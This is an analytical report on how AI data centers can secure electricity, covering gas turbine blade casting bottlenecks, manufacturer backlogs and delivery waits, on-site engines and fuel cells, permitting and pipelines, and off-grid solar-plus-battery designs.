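The hot section is the part of the turbine behind the burner, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades. Air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside each blade and out through tiny holes, covering the surface with a film of cooler air. A ceramic coating also protects the blade. Most large turbines on the US grid spin 3,600 times a minute, so each blade pulls outward with around 20,000 times its own weight.

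A large turbine has several hundred blades and vanes (fixed parts that steer the gas between rows of blades). Turbine makers can add machine tools and assembly workers fairly quickly, but they can't ship a turbine without all its blades.

To cast a blade, workers first mold a brittle ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages. They inject wax around it to form a copy of the blade, dip the wax repeatedly in ceramic slurry to build up a shell, then melt out the wax and fire the shell. Finally, they pour molten alloy in a vacuum into the space between the core and the shell.

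Metal that cools from all sides forms many small crystals, and cracks tend to start where crystals meet as a hot blade slowly stretches under load. In directional solidification, the mold stands on a cold plate and moves slowly out of the furnace, so the metal freezes from the bottom up. The crystals then grow along the length of the blade, with few boundaries across the direction of the pull. For a single-crystal blade, the metal first freezes through a narrow spiral passage, which lets only one crystal through to fill the mold. The mold moves only a few millimeters a minute, so a long blade spends hours in the furnace. Workers then dissolve the core, heat-treat the blade, X-ray it, drill the cooling holes and apply the coating.

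Casting can go wrong in many ways. For example, the core may shift or crack, or a stray crystal may form. Blades for power plants are larger than those for jet engines and cool more slowly, which makes defects more likely. Reducing defects can add a lot of output without a new foundry. Suppose casting a blade takes eight steps and 95% of the blades pass each one, so 66% come out usable. If 98% passed each step, 85% would be usable, and the same furnaces would produce 28% more usable blades.

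New casting lines start slowly. A single broken blade can wreck a turbine, so the turbine maker cuts up and tests sample castings and approves the process for each part separately, which can take a year or more. Four Western firms dominate the casting: Howmet, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They have approved processes for hundreds of parts, and for most of the past two decades demand was too weak to attract competitors.

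Howmet told investors in late 2025 that it expected its gas turbine sales, then about $1 billion a year, to double in three to five years. That implies growth of 15–26% a year, though some of it will come from higher prices. The company has been wary of building more capacity than its customers commit to using. Its caution matters because it also makes blades for jet engines, and Airbus and Boeing have years of orders to fill. The two businesses compete for engineers, alloys and, in some cases, furnaces.

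Existing power plants need blades too. GE Vernova has 720 GW of turbines in service, of which about 200 GW run nearly every day (GE Vernova 2026). If those 200 GW need a new set of hot-section blades every six to eight years, they use as many blades each year as 25–33 GW of new turbines, which is more than GE Vernova builds in a year. Owners could free up castings for new turbines by more often repairing old blades instead of replacing them, at some risk of breakdowns.

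### The order books

GE Vernova counts firm orders and slot reservations together. GE Vernova (2026) said at an investor conference that a customer who reserves a slot has often paid 20–25% of the turbine's price but may not yet have a construction contract or a fuel supply. In July 2026 the company had 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, or 116 GW in total. This rose to 122 GW by the end of September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. These figures include aeroderivative turbines, smaller machines adapted from jet engines.

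GE Vernova's queue for gas turbines has grown much faster than the company expected. It rose from 55 GW in mid-2025 to 83 GW at the end of that year, and in January 2026 the company forecast that it would reach about 100 GW by the end of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). The queue passed 100 GW that spring.

Output has also risen. *GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that the company installed almost 200 new machines and hired about 800 production workers in 2025, aiming to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. It seems to have reached that target. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports 52 GW of new contracts in the first nine months of 2026, while the total under contract rose by only 39 GW. The company must therefore have shipped about 13 GW, including about 5 GW in the third quarter, a rate of 20 GW a year.

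| Maker | Turbines on order or reserved | Yearly output in 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW | 20 GW | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW | About 20 GW | About 30 GW by 2030 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large models only | About 10 GW | Double its capacity |

The output figures for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are rough estimates. The Siemens Energy backlog figure is from earlier in 2026, and the backlog has probably grown since. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reported in November that the company's orders for all products had reached €164 billion and that new orders were still coming in at a record pace. Mitsubishi's 35 GW backlog figure is from August, when *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026) also reported the company's plan to double capacity.

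### How long a new customer waits

At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would take six and a half years to work through 130 GW. If output rises as planned, the wait is shorter:

| Year | Output | Left of the 130 GW at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 GW | 110 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 86 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 59 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 29 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | None |

The figures for 2027 and 2029 are assumptions that fit the company's targets. A customer who joins the queue now would wait five years and get a turbine around the end of 2031. This roughly matches what the company tells investors. It expects to have sold more than half of its 2031 slots by the end of 2026. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was already taking reservations for 2031. Some slots in 2030 and 2031 are therefore still open.

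The queue shortens most if production grows early. If GE Vernova made 30 GW in 2028 and 40 GW in each of the next two years, it would clear the 130 GW queue by the end of 2030, a year sooner. If customers canceled 20 GW of reservations, everyone behind them would move up by about eight months.

For Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, the same method gives a wait of about three years, with delivery around the end of 2029. A new customer should probably expect delivery in 2030, because both companies have taken more orders since those figures came out.

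### How much could go to US data centers

GE Vernova is on course to sign contracts for about 65 GW of gas turbines in 2026, since its total under contract will rise by 47 GW while it ships around 18 GW. If it wins 35–45% of the world's orders, customers worldwide are signing for 145–185 GW. Factories worldwide make about 60 GW a year, with 50 GW from the three large makers and perhaps 10 GW from everyone else. Some customers are reserving slots just in case, but even half of 145 GW would exceed what the factories can make.

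Data centers account for about 20% of the gigawatts that GE Vernova has under contract. If the share is similar at other makers and three-quarters of those data centers are in the United States, US data centers will get 15% of the world's turbine output. Including the turbines that US utilities buy to supply data centers could double that share.

| Year of delivery | World output | For US data centers |
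|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60 GW | 9–18 GW |
| 2030 | 95 GW | 14–29 GW |

The total for 2030 assumes that all three large makers reach their targets and that the smaller makers grow to 15 GW. Plants usually start up a year or more after their turbines arrive. Steam turbines would add to the supply where makers' totals exclude them. Even so, large gas turbines can power only part of AI's growth, which on the slower trend will add 55 GW worldwide in 2027 alone.

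### Why makers expand slowly

GE Vernova plans to go from 20 to 30 GW, growing about 11% a year, by adding machinery and using more efficient methods in its existing factories. GE Vernova (2025) said in December that half of the first 4 GW would come from its factory in Belfort, France, which has spare capacity to make an older, less efficient 90 MW model. The other half would come from Greenville, South Carolina. Expanding this way is cheap and would leave the company with few empty buildings if orders fell sharply.

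Orders for gas turbines have fallen sharply before. US developers rushed to build gas plants around 2000 and added 57 GW in 2002 alone, but they had overestimated demand. Several of the power companies behind the boom got into financial trouble, and yearly additions fell by more than three-quarters by 2006. A second slump came in the 2010s as solar and wind power got cheaper. In 2017, Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. That winter, GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced nearly 7,000, many of them also in power.

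Turbine makers now say this boom will last. Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could persist through 2035, and note that many orders come from outside the data center industry. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, describes a growth opportunity lasting several decades. If they fully believed this, they would probably build new factories. But a factory that opens in 2030 would have to recoup its cost in the 2030s, when solar panels, batteries and small reactors may take much of the market.

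Turbine makers also profit from the shortage. GE Vernova's turbine orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those of late 2025. ServerNews reports that the average price per kilowatt for all of 2026 should be nearly 50% above 2025, partly because customers are buying more of the expensive aeroderivative models. A manufacturer that adds too much capacity could lose these higher prices as well as its backlog of orders.

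### Could AI companies pay their way to the front?

AI companies can outbid most other buyers. If a large turbine costs $600 per kilowatt, the three turbines that the example campus needs would cost about $680 million. Paying double would cost as much as leaving the campus's hardware idle for seven weeks.

AI companies could try to buy slots from traditional customers such as utilities, which hold about 80% of GE Vernova's contracts. But a utility that has promised regulators a new plant can't easily sell its turbine, and the maker may have to agree to the transfer. The turbine may also be built for the wrong frequency, since US turbines run at 60 cycles a second and those for most other countries run at 50. An off-grid campus could run at 50, since most servers accept either frequency, but it would need cooling equipment made for 50.

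Buying a slot from a utility that ordered the turbine to serve data centers also adds little power for AI as a whole.

To get GE Vernova to add capacity and so increase supply, an AI company would have to offer protection against a slump in demand, such as a contract to pay for ten years of output whether or not it needs the turbines. GE Vernova isn't short of money, since customers' down payments already cover its expansion. In October 2026 it had $16.8 billion in cash, and its board doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion.

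Such a contract could be worth signing, because getting a single gigawatt campus running one year earlier saves about $5 billion in idle hardware, which could pay for a lot of factory space. But the AI company that signed it would bear the risk, and its rivals would also benefit from the extra supply unless it reserved the output for itself. Elon Musk has suggested that his companies may have to cast their own turbine blades.

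A foundry that a company starts planning today might take two years to build and another year or more to get its first parts approved, so its blades would reach power plants around 2031. Existing foundries could add furnaces and shifts sooner. Guaranteed contracts signed in early 2027 could add perhaps 10–20 GW a year to world turbine output by 2030, but would probably have little effect before 2029.

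### New suppliers

Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company that makes 380 MW turbines, has gained the most from the shortage. In October 2025 it sold two to a US technology company for delivery by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. Later customers will have to wait longer. ServerNews reports that Doosan has since overtaken Siemens Energy in number of US gas turbine orders. Doosan developed its turbine with South Korean suppliers, so its growth depends less on the four Western casting firms.

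The Italian company Ansaldo Energia sells large turbines for both American and European grids, but it has made only a few a year. A buyer should ask who will cast the blades, since a foundry may schedule a small customer like Ansaldo after GE Vernova and Siemens Energy.

Chinese firms such as Shanghai Electric, Dongfang and Harbin have long built large turbines with Western or Japanese partners. China's own designs are newer, and engineers first fired a Chinese-designed 300 MW turbine in 2024. Tariffs and security rules will keep most of these turbines out of the United States. Chinese turbines could still shorten the queue for Western turbines if customers in Asia and the Middle East bought them instead.

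New suppliers have shorter operating records, which makes lenders and insurers cautious. An AI company that pays in cash can accept more risk, especially if it buys a spare turbine. If Doosan, Ansaldo and others doubled their combined output to 20 GW, they would add 10 GW, as much as GE Vernova plans to add.

### When the example campus would get power

The company's best chance of getting a turbine early is to call Doosan and Ansaldo first while also looking for a utility or developer whose own project has stalled. The company can get its air permit and prepare the site while it waits. Installing and testing a simple-cycle turbine then takes about nine months to a year. The first turbine would cover the first 100 MW, and three would supply the full gigawatt.

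| Way of ordering | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| New order from GE Vernova | 2032 (range 2031–2033) | Late 2032 (range 2031–2034) |
| New order from Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi | 2031 (range 2030–2032) | Late 2031 (range 2030–2033) |
| Newer maker or another buyer's slot | 2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) | 2030 (range 2029–2031) |

These dates assume that a gas pipeline with enough spare capacity runs close to the site. Adding steam turbines would take another year or two, but the campus could run at full power in the meantime. Only the newer makers and resold slots come close to the dates for a flexible grid connection, which are late 2028 for the first 100 MW and early 2030 for the full gigawatt.

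## Generating on site with smaller gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

A data center can also make its own electricity with dozens or hundreds of smaller machines. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the machines are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Some campuses use it as bridge power until they are connected to the grid, and others plan to stay off-grid. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) observed in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that the supplier with the earliest believable delivery date tends to win the order, whatever type of machine it sells.

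### Five kinds of machine

An aeroderivative turbine, adapted from a jet engine, is light enough to travel on trailers, and crews can install one in two to four weeks. Small industrial turbines, designed for use on the ground, work the same way but run cooler, so they cost less to maintain. They take about 20 minutes to start, compared with 5–10 for an aeroderivative turbine.

In a reciprocating engine, as in a car engine, gas burns in cylinders and pushes pistons that turn a shaft. The metal stays much cooler than in a turbine, so most parts can be ordinary iron and steel. Small, fast-turning engines fit in shipping containers, but the largest can take ten months to install.

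A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air passes through a hot ceramic layer as charged particles and combines with hydrogen from the gas, and this reaction drives a current. Bloom Energy, the main maker, packs the cells into 325 kW units, so a gigawatt needs about 3,100 units.

The fifth option is an old technology, a gas-fired boiler that makes steam to drive a turbine. Factories build packaged boilers with burners and controls included, which leaves little work to do on site. This kind of plant wastes more fuel than the other options, but it doesn't need the hot section of a gas turbine.

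| Machine | Unit size | Efficiency | Cost per kW | Wait for a new order | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 36–41% | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months or more | No total published |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months or more | Solar Turbines: 0.6 GW (2020–2024 average) |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 42–48% | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | INNIO: 3.5 GW in 2025 |
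| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | Up to 2 years | Bloom: 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Boiler and steam turbine | 10–300 MW | 30–38% | About $2,000 | 12–15 months | Under 50 GW of steam turbines in 2019 |

Most of the costs and waits come from Pandey and colleagues and date from late 2025. The efficiencies are typical values. The wait for fuel cells is an estimate based on Bloom's data center orders, which total about 3.8 GW, or nearly two years of output.

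Steam turbines have the most spare factory capacity. Makers produced close to 140 GW in 2015, according to Power Magazine's *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*. The data center developer Applied Digital is getting 1.2 GW of boilers and steam turbines for $2.4 billion, planned to start in late 2028. The boiler maker, Babcock & Wilcox, received the final go-ahead in March 2026, about two and a half years before even the first power is due. Babcock & Wilcox's *FastPower℠ for Data Centers & Industrial Applications* advertises "as little as 24 months."

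In August the company ordered another gigawatt of steam turbines for delivery within 12 to 15 months (BIC Magazine, 2026). The order is for 20 sets, some with no announced buyer (Marcellus Drilling News, *Babcock & Wilcox*). The company behind the example campus should ask about those sets.

### Used and rebuilt turbines

PROENERGY, a Missouri company, overhauls engines from old Boeing 747s and turns them into 50 MW generators. In April 2026 it agreed to supply 13 of these generators to the developer Crusoe by summer 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Delivering all 650 MW would take about 14 months, much less time than getting most new turbines of this size.

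Some buyers look for turbines that other companies bought and never ran. In June the power company Hallador Energy acquired 460 MW of unused Siemens turbines, which Siemens will refurbish (Bigica, 2026, *The Gigawatt Era*). One resold delivery slot was priced 16% above the factory price, or 46% above it with all costs included (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). At the table's prices, a 46% premium on the whole example plant would add about $1 billion, the same as the cost of leaving the hardware idle for ten weeks.

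An aircraft engine rebuilt to generate electricity adds to the world's power supply, but moving a turbine from a working plant only changes who gets the electricity. The supply of good used machines is also limited, and rebuilding them still requires new blades from the same foundries that supply large turbines.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now SpaceXAI, made on-site generation famous. In 2024 it built Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with 100,000 AI chips, in four months. It rented 16 MW turbines and 34 truck-mounted engine systems instead of waiting for the grid.

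The power draw of xAI's chips jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. These swings wore out the turbine shafts by twisting them back and forth, so xAI added 150 MW of batteries. xAI also got permits for only 15 turbines but ran 35, according to Owen's (2026) summary of a CNBC documentary. Colossus 1 has since moved to grid power, with gas units and batteries as backup.

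For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Tennessee and the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An xAI affiliate bought the plant site in July 2025, and Mississippi's regulator allowed portable turbines to run there for up to a year without air permits. Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July 2026 the site had 69 temporary turbines and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW. xAI had therefore added an average of nearly 150 MW a month since the purchase. At that rate, it would take seven months to add enough capacity for the example campus.

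The legal trouble grew as quickly:

- **February 2026.** Thermal images from a drone showed turbines running without permits, as Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, reported.
- **March.** Mississippi's Permit Board approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW.
- **April.** The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the temporary ones.
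- **June.** The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.
- **July.** Regulators' emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines, twice what xAI had admitted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. At the end of the month the company agreed to remove all the temporary turbines by 2027, as Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reported.
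- **November.** The board upheld the permanent permit after a two-day hearing, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

SpaceXAI got its power on time, but it risked a court order that could have left a gigawatt of AI hardware idle. Another company would find this harder to copy, because a federal rule of January 2026 confirmed that emission standards apply even to portable turbines if they burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, as a turbine of only about 1 MW does.

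### Meta's plants in Ohio

Meta and the pipeline company Williams chose a more conventional approach in New Albany, Ohio, with two plants that can each deliver 200 MW. Pandey and colleagues list the machines at one of them, Socrates South: nine turbines of 16.5 MW, three of 23 MW, three of 14.3 MW and 15 engines of 3.1 MW. Their combined capacity is 306 MW. Most of the turbines run steadily, and the engines start quickly if a turbine fails.

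The mix of four models suggests that Williams bought whatever it could get in time, and its mechanics now have to stock parts for all four. Williams also had to build a pipeline, and finished the first phase by May 2026, according to DiChristopher and Staines (2026). Construction at Socrates South was under way by November 2025, and Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* still listed Meta's Ohio capacity as under construction in mid-2026.

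A plant is simpler when all its engines are the same model. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 identical 4.25 MW engines. OpenAI and Oracle ordered the plant in October 2025, and in September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start imminently. That would be about a year from order to first power, although the supplier may have reserved the engines earlier.

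### How many machines a gigawatt needs

An off-grid campus needs spare machines to be as reliable as the US grid, which delivers power about 99.93% of the time and so fails for roughly six hours a year. Suppose that each machine is out of service 5% of the time, for repairs or maintenance, and that failures are independent. Smaller machines then need less spare capacity to match the grid:

| Machine | Needed for 1 GW | Needed to match the grid | Total capacity |
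|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW engine | 236 | 262 | 1,110 MW |
| 30 MW aeroderivative turbine | 34 | 42 | 1,260 MW |
| 50 MW boiler and steam turbine | 20 | 26 | 1,300 MW |
| 380 MW large turbine | 3 | 6 | 2,280 MW |

The figure for engines fits the Shackelford plant, where 10–17% of the capacity is for redundancy. The plant has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power, but most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days. Turbines also lose power in hot weather, so a campus in the Southwest might need 10–20% more turbines.

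An AI company doesn't have to match the grid's reliability. If one more turbine fails than the spares can cover, the campus can slow down 3% of its chips and keep the rest running. With 38 aeroderivative turbines, the campus's power shortfall would average less than 2 MW, wasting about $8 million of hardware time a year. A 39th turbine would cost about $55 million and save less than $6 million a year. The example campus therefore needs about 1.1–1.3 GW of generating capacity.

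Spare machines don't help with failures that affect the whole site, such as a broken pipeline. An off-grid plant also has to keep its own voltage and frequency steady. The heavy spinning parts of engines and turbines help with this. In a short circuit, these machines also deliver five to ten times their normal current, which trips breakers. Fuel cells and batteries deliver at most about twice their normal current, so some faults might not trip an ordinary breaker. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors, which store energy for sudden jumps in demand. The 2.45 GW fuel-cell plant planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico might need 1.6 GW of them, according to Holbrook and colleagues, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

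### What the power costs

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $3.9 billion for the example campus. Spread over 15 years at 10% interest, that is $510 million a year. Gas at $4 per million Btu adds $220 million a year, and maintenance adds perhaps $60 million. The total is about $790 million a year, or 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8 cents from the grid.

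The extra $300 million a year is what three weeks of idle AI hardware would cost. At the machine prices in the first table, the plant would cost only $2.1 billion and its power about 9 cents. But if the company used the plant for just three years and couldn't resell it, the power would cost far more than 13 cents.

### Gas pipelines

At full power, a gigawatt of small turbines burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. A nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity. The company needs a firm contract, which obliges the pipeline operator to deliver, because gas supplied under an interruptible contract can be cut off in a cold week when homes need it.

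New pipelines are quickest to build in Texas, where a line that stays inside the state needs approval mainly from one state agency. However, the builder of a private line can't take land by eminent domain, so a single unwilling landowner can force a new route. One Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles of pipeline.

Gas pipelines that need federal approval take longer. A 13-mile pipeline to the gas plants meant to power Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should take 19 months from application to first gas. The pipeline for Project Jupiter was due in August 2026 but had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect it to start delivering gas in April or May 2027.

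Trucks can deliver compressed gas in the meantime. If each carries 0.4 million cubic feet, generating 100 MW takes about 50 deliveries a day and generating a gigawatt takes 500, so trucks are practical only for the first buildings.

### Air permits

Gas turbines and engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A US plant that could emit 250 tons a year generally needs a full federal review, with computer modeling, public comment and modern pollution controls. A steam plant can need the full review at 100 tons. The threshold is also lower in areas with dirty air, and is only 25 tons in Dallas and Houston. Regulators must decide within a year of receiving a complete application, but preparing one also takes time.

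With good controls, the example campus would emit about 970 tons a year if its turbines ran nonstop. Project Jupiter's developer tried to avoid the full review by splitting its turbines into two plants, each with emissions capped just under the 250-ton threshold. The state objected that limits so close to the threshold were unenforceable. The developer lowered the caps, but about 7,000 public comments led to a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells.

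The new design would emit about 37 tons a year. At that rate, fuel cells for the example campus would emit 15 tons, low enough even for Dallas. One 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got a standard permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. Using fuel cells doesn't prevent every dispute, though. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process for Project Jupiter, and in September it refused to let the process resume.

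Portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year are exempt from these permits, so the company could use them for its first 100 MW while it waits for the main permit.

### Maintenance and neighbors

If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, mechanics at the example campus would do about 20 services a week. Engines also need a partial overhaul after roughly two and a half years and a major one after seven to ten. Owners of aeroderivative turbines can sometimes swap a worn core for a rebuilt one. Fuel cells wear out in five or six years, and replacing them makes up most of their service cost.

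Noise can turn a town against a plant. Gaffney described a constant drone in Southaven, like an airplane taking off, that a $7 million sound wall did little to reduce. A company that builds far from homes will face fewer lawsuits but may need a longer pipeline. Fuel cells are the easiest to put near people because they are quieter and cleaner than turbines or engines.

### These order books are filling too

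Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power for AI, of which buyers placed about 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026. GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative turbines that quarter, according to Turbomachinery International's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). At 34–57 MW each, that is 2–3.5 GW. Baker Hughes has effectively sold out of its small NovaLT turbines through 2028. Caterpillar, which makes engines and owns Solar Turbines, had a $78 billion backlog across all its products, nearly double the previous year's, according to Owens's *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (2026).

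Engine makers are expanding faster than the makers of large turbines. INNIO plans to grow from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW in 2030, or 23% a year, about twice GE Vernova's planned rate. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level and restarting production of a 10 MW model it dropped in 2022. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders has also grown, from 12 to 22 in a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

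### How much is planned and running

Thomas counts 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with about 90 GW of capacity. Only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, including 1.5 GW at xAI. Another 1 GW was under construction and 32 GW had permits. Thomas expects around 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5–13 GW by the end of 2027.

Forecasts for later years differ widely. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than 40 GW by 2028. DiChristopher and Staines report a forecast of 22–32 GW in North America by 2030, and Enverus (2026) expects 22.5 GW of new US data centers to run on their own power between 2026 and 2030. The highest forecast comes from analysts who track equipment orders, and the machines may well arrive on their schedule. But with so little under construction, permits and pipelines will probably hold many projects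 back, so 40 GW by 2028 looks too high.

### When the example campus would get power

The company's fastest plan is to start with portable engines and trucked gas, apply for the main permit immediately and buy whatever machines it can get. It should also divide the campus into blocks, each with its own generators, so that it doesn't have to wait for large transformers.

| Source of power | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
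|---|---|---|
| Portable engines, then a mix of machines | Late 2027 (range mid-2027 to mid-2028) | Early 2029 (range mid-2028 to 2030) |
| New engines | Mid-2028 (range early 2028 to 2029) | Mid-2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) |
| Fuel cells | Mid-2028 (range late 2027 to early 2029) | 2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) |
| Boilers and steam turbines | Early 2029 (range mid-2028 to 2029) | Late 2029 (range 2029–2030) |
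| New small turbines | 2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) | 2030 (range 2029–2031) |

These dates assume a site near a pipeline with spare capacity, in a state that issues permits quickly. The mixed plan would deliver both the first 100 MW and the full gigawatt about a year sooner than a flexible grid connection would.

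## Running off the grid on solar panels and batteries

An off-grid campus that runs on solar panels and batteries needs no turbines or interconnection study, and it may not need a gas pipeline. Factories already make panels and batteries in huge numbers. But panels produce nothing at night, so the example campus would need several gigawatts of panels for each gigawatt it uses, and it would have to store most of the energy.

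### Sizing the panels and batteries

A campus that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. At a capacity factor of 25%, typical of a sunny US site, 1 GW of panels makes 6 GWh a day. Four gigawatts of panels would therefore be just enough if the system had no losses.

About 8 GWh can go straight from the panels to the campus during the day. The other 16 GWh has to pass through batteries, which return roughly 85% of the energy they receive, so the panels must send them 19 GWh. The panels must therefore generate 27 GWh a day, which takes 4.5 GW of panels. Losses in cables and converters, and the slow aging of the panels, raise the requirement to about 5 GW.

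At midday these panels produce up to 4 GW more than the campus uses. Grid batteries usually take about four hours to charge, so 16 GWh of them can absorb the surplus.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) assumes that each gigawatt of solar panels takes up 30 square kilometers, so the example campus would need 150 square kilometers, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes 4.17 acres per megawatt, which gives about 85 square kilometers for the same campus.

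### Clouds and winter

Suppose a storm cuts the panels' output to a quarter of its average for three days. They make 7.5 GWh a day instead of 30, and the campus falls about 50 GWh short. The batteries hold only one night's energy, so they are empty by the first morning. The company could buy another 50 GWh of batteries, or install 16 GW of panels, enough to run the campus under cloud. Either would cost more than $10 billion, and the extra equipment would do little for most of the year. Winter causes a milder shortage, since even a clear December day may yield less than 27 GWh.

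Newkirk and colleagues simulated off-grid solar power hour by hour at 4,317 places across the continental United States. They modeled a data center with 100,000 AI chips and a peak draw of about 131 MW, then searched for the cheapest mix of panels and batteries that would meet its full demand in 99% of hours. In West Texas, the power cost 33 cents per kilowatt-hour with ordinary AC equipment and 27 cents if the whole site ran on DC.

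Cost depended far more on the worst five-day stretch of weather than on total yearly sunshine. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power cost 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. These estimates are slightly optimistic because they use a typical weather year. Across 28 sites, the typical-year cost was a median of 4.5% below the average cost using actual weather from 2010 to 2023.

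The more a chip's time is worth, the more it makes sense to spend on reliability. Newkirk and colleagues value that time at the chip's rental price of $2.40 an hour. At that price, going from 90% to 99% uptime is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which justifies the extra equipment in every US climate zone they tested except Seattle's. Going beyond 99.9% isn't worth the cost anywhere. But if we count only the cost of the example campus's idle hardware, going from 90% to 99% saves $450 million a year, or about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that values its chips this way should look for a cheaper way to raise uptime than adding batteries.

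### Why most designs add gas backup

A gigawatt of gas engines with a few spares costs about $2 billion. The cheapest way to cover the three-day storm with batteries costs five times as much. If the engines supply only 10% of the campus's energy, they use about $30 million of fuel a year, so their efficiency hardly matters.

The backup plant would also be easier to permit. Running a tenth of the time, it would emit about 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, too little to need a full federal review in most areas. The campus could store its backup fuel on site. Diesel generators would need about 12 million liters to cover the three-day storm, which would require a large tank farm, but that would be much quicker to build than many pipelines.

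However, a company that wants a full set of backup engines has to wait in the same manufacturers' queues as one building a gas-powered campus. If it can get a gigawatt of engines and the fuel for them, it can run the campus on them right away, and the solar panels only reduce fuel use and emissions. Solar power gets the campus running sooner only if the company buys fewer engines and slows its chips in bad weather. Most data centers already buy diesel generators for emergencies, but their permits may not allow enough running hours to back up the solar panels.

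*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes storing summer energy as hydrogen for a 1 GW data center, because batteries are too expensive for seasonal storage. This would avoid fossil fuels but require building another large plant.

### The December 2024 study

Much of the interest in this approach comes from *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough*, a study of off-grid data centers in the US Southwest that combine solar panels, batteries and gas generators. Kyle Baranko and colleagues at the software company Paces, the developer Scale Microgrids and the payments company Stripe published it in December 2024.

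Their calculator uses a site's hourly weather record to calculate how much power the panels produce. It then tracks the flow of power among the panels, batteries, generators and data center, and works out a yearly budget and a cost per megawatt-hour from the equipment and fuel needed. A public copy, pythonergy's *clean_ai*, lists these steps. The researchers ran thousands of combinations and compared the results with an all-gas plant.

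| Share of energy from solar | Cost compared with off-grid gas |
|---|---|
| 44% | Nearly the same |
| 75–80% | Higher, but below the cost of power from the Three Mile Island restart |
| 90% | $23 more per megawatt-hour |

The 44% and 90% figures come from the researchers' own summary, North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. James McWalter, the head of Paces, gave the middle figure in MCJ's interview *Accelerating Data Center and Renewable Energy Siting with Paces* (2025). The 90% design avoids carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of about $50 per ton.

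The researchers also found enough suitable land for over 1,200 GW of data centers. Their layout for a 500 MW site, described in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt 2025), has 19.7 square miles of panels, 0.12 square miles of batteries and 0.04 square miles of gas generators. At that density, 1,200 GW would cover about 120,000 square kilometers, or two-fifths of Arizona. Even if local opposition ruled out 95% of this land, the rest would still have room for 60 GW.

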